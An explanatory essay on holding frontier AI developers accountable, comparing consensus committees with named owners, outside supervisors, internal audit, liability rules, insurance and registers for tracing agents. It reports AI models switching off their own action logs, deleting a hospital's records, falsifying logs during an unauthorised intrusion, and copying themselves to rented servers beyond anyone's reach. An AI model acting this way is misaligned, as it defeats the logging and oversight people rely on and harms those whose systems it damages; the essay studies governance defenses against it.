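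British bankers reported more careful decisions under similar rules, but the rules also produced empty paperwork, such as Carlos Abarca's assurance that TSB's supplier was ready. A written answer to a specific objection is harder to fake, because a reader can compare it with the objection. Executives may also make someone junior the owner. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, players who feared punishment often handed the choice to a partner. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want owners senior enough that naming them matters.

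The supervisor would lead a team inside the company and could stop training runs above a set amount of computing power, the release of models above a set level of capability, and the use of agents outside a closed test environment. Participating developers would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisor directly. The evidence for this kind of supervision is better, since companies that settled with prosecutors broke fewer rules while they had an outside monitor. The improvement didn't last after the monitor left, which is a reason to make the supervisor permanent.

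Companies with monitors also produced fewer patents, and an AI developer may fear falling behind its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the power to stop training and releases should take effect only once an agreed number of developers have signed up. They admit that a contract can't bind a company that withdraws or moves its work abroad, so they expect governments will eventually have to legislate. For now they ask developers only to publish who holds which powers. The supervisor must also be willing to act. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

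Their last measure is to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company finishes a new model every five months, and its only review team needs seven months for each. The first review ends seven months after its model is ready, the second nine months after, and the third eleven. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog review debt. They want each developer to announce in advance which questions it will settle before it takes the next step, though they don't think checking must be faster than building.

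No study covered so far tests this idea. A company could start counting building time late or define the review narrowly, and a long review can still be a bad one. Three of the four researchers work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the proposals.

### A release that the safety team doubts

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Tuesday, a few days before a rival's launch. In 3 of 200 long test tasks, the model switched off the log of its actions. If this happened as often in ordinary use, 10,000 long tasks a day would produce about 150 cases. Priya, who leads the safety team, doesn't know why the model did this and wants four more weeks of testing.

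Suppose a committee of six decides by consensus. Priya's manager tells the others that her team has "some reservations" but gives no figures. The head of security assumes the safety team would object if the problem were serious. The head of product assumes security has looked at the logs. The chair asks whether anyone objects, nobody does, and the minutes record that the committee agreed to proceed.

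Any of the six could have stopped the release, and each would have done so if the decision had been hers alone, but whoever objected would have annoyed the other five. If each member minds annoying the others a fifth as much as she values stopping the release, Diekmann's formula gives a 14% chance that all six stay silent. If she minds it half as much, the chance is 44%.

Now imagine that Daniel, the head of deployment, owns the decision. Priya sends him and the supervisor half a page with the figures, what she doesn't understand, and what evidence would reassure her. Daniel can't release the model until he has replied in writing. He could delay it or release it with long tasks switched off, but he releases it in full and writes that a separate program, which the model can't reach, also records the model's actions.

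| | Committee that decides by consensus | Named owner who must answer in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows what? | Priya knows the figures, but the committee hears only of reservations | Priya, Daniel and the supervisor all know the figures |
| Who can stop the release? | Any member, by objecting in front of the others | Daniel, or the supervisor if the model is above the agreed level of capability |
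| Who answers later? | The committee as a whole, from minutes that give no reasons | Daniel, from his written reply |

Two weeks after the release, the model deletes a hospital's appointment records and switches off its log. If Daniel had confirmed that the separate program worked, he made a defensible decision that turned out badly. If he had never checked, he was careless, whether or not the hospital lost anything. But a review is much more likely after harm, so careless owners who were lucky would usually escape one. The supervisor could reduce this unfairness by also reviewing a sample of decisions that turned out well.

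If a committee of six made the decision, each member could truthfully tell an investigator that the other five had agreed. British regulators faced the same problem after the financial crisis. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013) calls it an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility".

But relying on Daniel alone is risky too, because he may be reckless or under pressure to beat the rival. A committee of six has six people who could object. In Campos-Mercade's model, if the burden of objecting is a fifth of the benefit, the committee is more likely to stop the release than one member picked at random, unless more than about 86% of people would object on their own. A better arrangement would let several people stop the release but make one person answer for going ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that before a rocket launch each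 station reports in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. The parliamentary commission also wanted one designated person to remain responsible for a decision even when a group made it, so Daniel could keep the committee and still have to answer for the release.

### Checks inside the company

Many companies divide risk management into three "lines". The teams that build and sell products manage the risks they create, specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this model to AI developers. At a research lab, responsibility would start with whoever leads a project and rise to the chief technology officer or chief scientist. In the example, Daniel would belong to the line that takes the risks and Priya to the one that challenges him. The auditors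 would check whether he answers her objections properly or only as a formality.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, focuses on internal auditors. Most directors work part-time and know mainly what the executives tell them. The chief risk officer can report how large a risk is, and an auditor independent of the executives can advise the board on how far to trust that report. Pausing a model is expensive, so staff have an incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough. Auditors could sit in on discussions about safeguards, read the documents, and hear warnings from employees that their managers had dismissed.

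Schuett's example of a badly informed board is OpenAI's in 2023. Some directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information, and they soon had to resign. Schuett accepts that it is hard to tell whether auditors would have made a difference.

There is little evidence that the three lines reduce harm. In 2022, Schuett found no high-quality study of the question, and research on internal audit often measures opinions. For example, a survey of 37 chief auditors at German multinationals found that managers of audited units thought their risks had fallen more than managers of other units did. In another survey, 96% of financial institutions in Austria, Germany and Switzerland had adopted the three lines, but banks that used them have had scandals, perhaps because they used them badly. According to the Chartered Institute of Internal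 Auditors, the parliamentary commission criticised British banks for blurring the lines.

Schuett quotes the most serious objection, from critics of the model: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Daniel may relax because Priya's team is checking, and Priya because the auditors will look later. At the school with the allergy list, a second check could make things worse if it made both teachers careless enough. It helps if the checks are different. Priya's team could test the AI model while the auditors examined whether her tests would have caught the problem, so that neither could leave its work to the other.

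Auditors can also become too close to the executives they examine, as Schuett warns. The parliamentary commission wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have direct access to the board, and one named director to oversee the treatment of whistleblowers. But the board also has to act on what it hears. The commission found that banks' non-executive directors had lacked the capacity or the incentive to challenge executives. Boeing's board was already discussing safety at every meeting when a panel blew off one of the company's planes.

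### Who should pay for the harm?

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe. The effect of lawsuits depends on who has to pay and what the victim has to prove.

| | Who pays? | What must the victim or the state show? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, the usual rule | The company | The company was careless | Courts must judge safety research that changes quickly |
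| Strict liability | The company, however careful it was | Its activity caused the harm | It can deter people from publishing open models |
| Personal liability | An executive | The executive ignored a known danger, or didn't take reasonable steps | It encourages defensive decisions, and no individual can pay for a disaster |
| Shared insurance | All the insured developers | Whatever the liability rule requires | Each developer bears less of the cost of its own mistakes |

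American courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting with dynamite, which stay dangerous even when everyone is careful. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that testing or using an advanced model belongs in the same category. The company that hosts a model and the customer who uses it might be jointly liable, so a victim could claim the whole loss from either. Judges wouldn't have to decide what counted as reasonable care. Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally limited the rule to physical harm, so it might not cover stolen data, but state legislatures could extend it.

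Strict liability by itself gives a company little reason to look for harm that nobody else has noticed. A fixed fine had the same effect on the drug company that was better off without a compliance team. A developer that finds its own agents on a stranger's computers would be identifying itself as the one who has to pay. Lower damages for developers that promptly disclose what they find would help, but victims would then need to get the rest of their compensation from somewhere else.

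The threat also weakens once the damage exceeds what a company owns. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets faces a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, and could halve that chance by spending $200 million. The precaution is worth the money because it would prevent $250 million of harm on average. But the company can't lose more than $10 billion, so the precaution would save it only $50 million on average, and it might not bother. Larger developers have more to lose, so this is mainly a problem with small ones.

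Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that the rule might curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. If a developer had to pay for whatever customers did with its model, it might prefer to run the services itself. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't see who uses them or switch the model off. Liability can't make such a developer more careful after publication, so it would mainly discourage publishing. Porcaro's version would make hosts and users liable, not volunteers who only publish weights, but cloud companies might respond by refusing to run open models.

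Some people would see fewer open models as a benefit. Altman has warned of a wave of cybersecurity problems from powerful open-source models, though his company competes with their makers.

Personal liability affects people who lose nothing when their company pays. Tsetis would punish executives only if they knew of a serious risk and released the system anyway, ignored or underfunded their safety teams, or hid problems from the public. He says that personal liability makes people worry about risks that aren't on a testing checklist.

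If executives are liable for what they know, they have a reason to avoid finding out. A duty to take reasonable steps, like the one on British bank managers, removes much of that incentive, because Daniel would be at fault for not asking about the 3 cases in 200. But such a duty also makes defensive decisions more likely. An executive who could be ruined by a release but faces no penalty for a delay might hold back a model that would have helped doctors. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that judging the decision instead of the outcome reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

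Developers could also insure one another, as American nuclear operators partly do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, to cover a few major developers against catastrophes. The insurer could inspect them, charge riskier ones more, pay for safety research, and refuse to cover a developer that ignored its advice. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, expects this to happen only if the law requires it. The law should also stop a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else.

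Insurance can make people less careful, because someone else pays. If five developers shared every loss equally, one that caused $10 billion of damage would pay only $2 billion. If it had to pay the first $3 billion itself and all five split the rest, it would pay $4.4 billion and the others $1.4 billion each. Each developer would still have a strong reason to avoid accidents, and some reason to monitor its rivals. But rivals can't monitor each other closely without seeing trade secrets, so the insurer's inspectors would have to do most of the monitoring.

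An insurer would also struggle to price the risk, because it would have few customers and no record of past catastrophes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Insurers could reasonably disagree about Claude's false tip to the police. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI, and notes that American law caps nuclear operators' liability at the insurance available to the industry. If AI had a similar cap, victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above it.

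### Agents whose owner nobody can trace

All of these rules work only if there is someone to sue. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, notes that California knew whom to sue over Hugging Face because the agents belonged to OpenAI. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. The bill wouldn't help if an agent had copied itself to a rented server, paid for it from its own digital wallet, and left no trace of who had started it. Lopez says that nobody has documented such a case, but that current technology would allow it.

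The more ordinary difficulty is that many agents may take part in one act. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a man who lets an AI system improve his home internet. It starts 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

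Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run but identifiable humans would have to own. Each of its legal acts would need a digital certificate, so that anyone could trace a contract or payment to the owners. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, similarly want every agent in a controlled market, including any created by other agents, to have an ID that leads to a verified owner. Agents might also have to deposit money before taking on risky tasks, and lose it if they caused harm.

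An escaped agent wouldn't apply for a certificate, but it would find it harder to pay for the computers it runs on if banks and cloud companies refused to serve agents without one. This works only if nearly all of them refuse, and honest users would face more checks. A certificate also identifies only the owner. In the Hugging Face case, outsiders knew the owner but not who had approved the restart.

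Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each company fill that gap with a register of its agents. Every agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and a date when it stops unless someone renews it. A separate system would record what the agent did, because OpenAI's agents had falsified their own logs. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues more generally that because an agent has no career or reputation to lose, the process that proposes an action shouldn't be the only one to approve and audit it. In the experiments with teams of AI agents, appointing a safety lead and writing down the requirements worked better than making every agent responsible.

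### How AI differs from banks and airlines

Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a handful of resident teams could supervise them all. Britain's banking rules, by comparison, covered about 1,500 banks and insurers in 2020. But having so few companies makes confidential reporting harder. NASA can make a pilot's report anonymous by removing the names because thousands of pilots fly similar planes, whereas a description of an unusual model might reveal the company and perhaps the team. Independent experts are also scarce, since many people qualified to supervise a developer have worked for one or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a waiting period before members of a supervisor's team can go to work for the developer.

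AI agents can also act too fast for anyone to approve each step. According to DeBardeleben, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents had taken over several days. A named owner can't answer for each action as a captain answers for a take-off, but can answer for the conditions, such as which systems the agents could reach and what would stop them automatically. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that running a system that acts faster than people can respond should count as an irreversible decision and require two people's approval.

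Some harms from AI may be impossible to reverse. Regulators can ground an aircraft, and a bank can repay its customers, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have downloaded. Reviews and fines also take time. British regulators fined Abarca five years after TSB's failed migration, and an AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. The power to stop a decision beforehand therefore matters more when a developer publishes a model's weights than when it runs the model on its own computers and can still withdraw it. Daniel could reasonably accept a doubt about a model the developer runs itself that ought to stop him if the weights were to be published.
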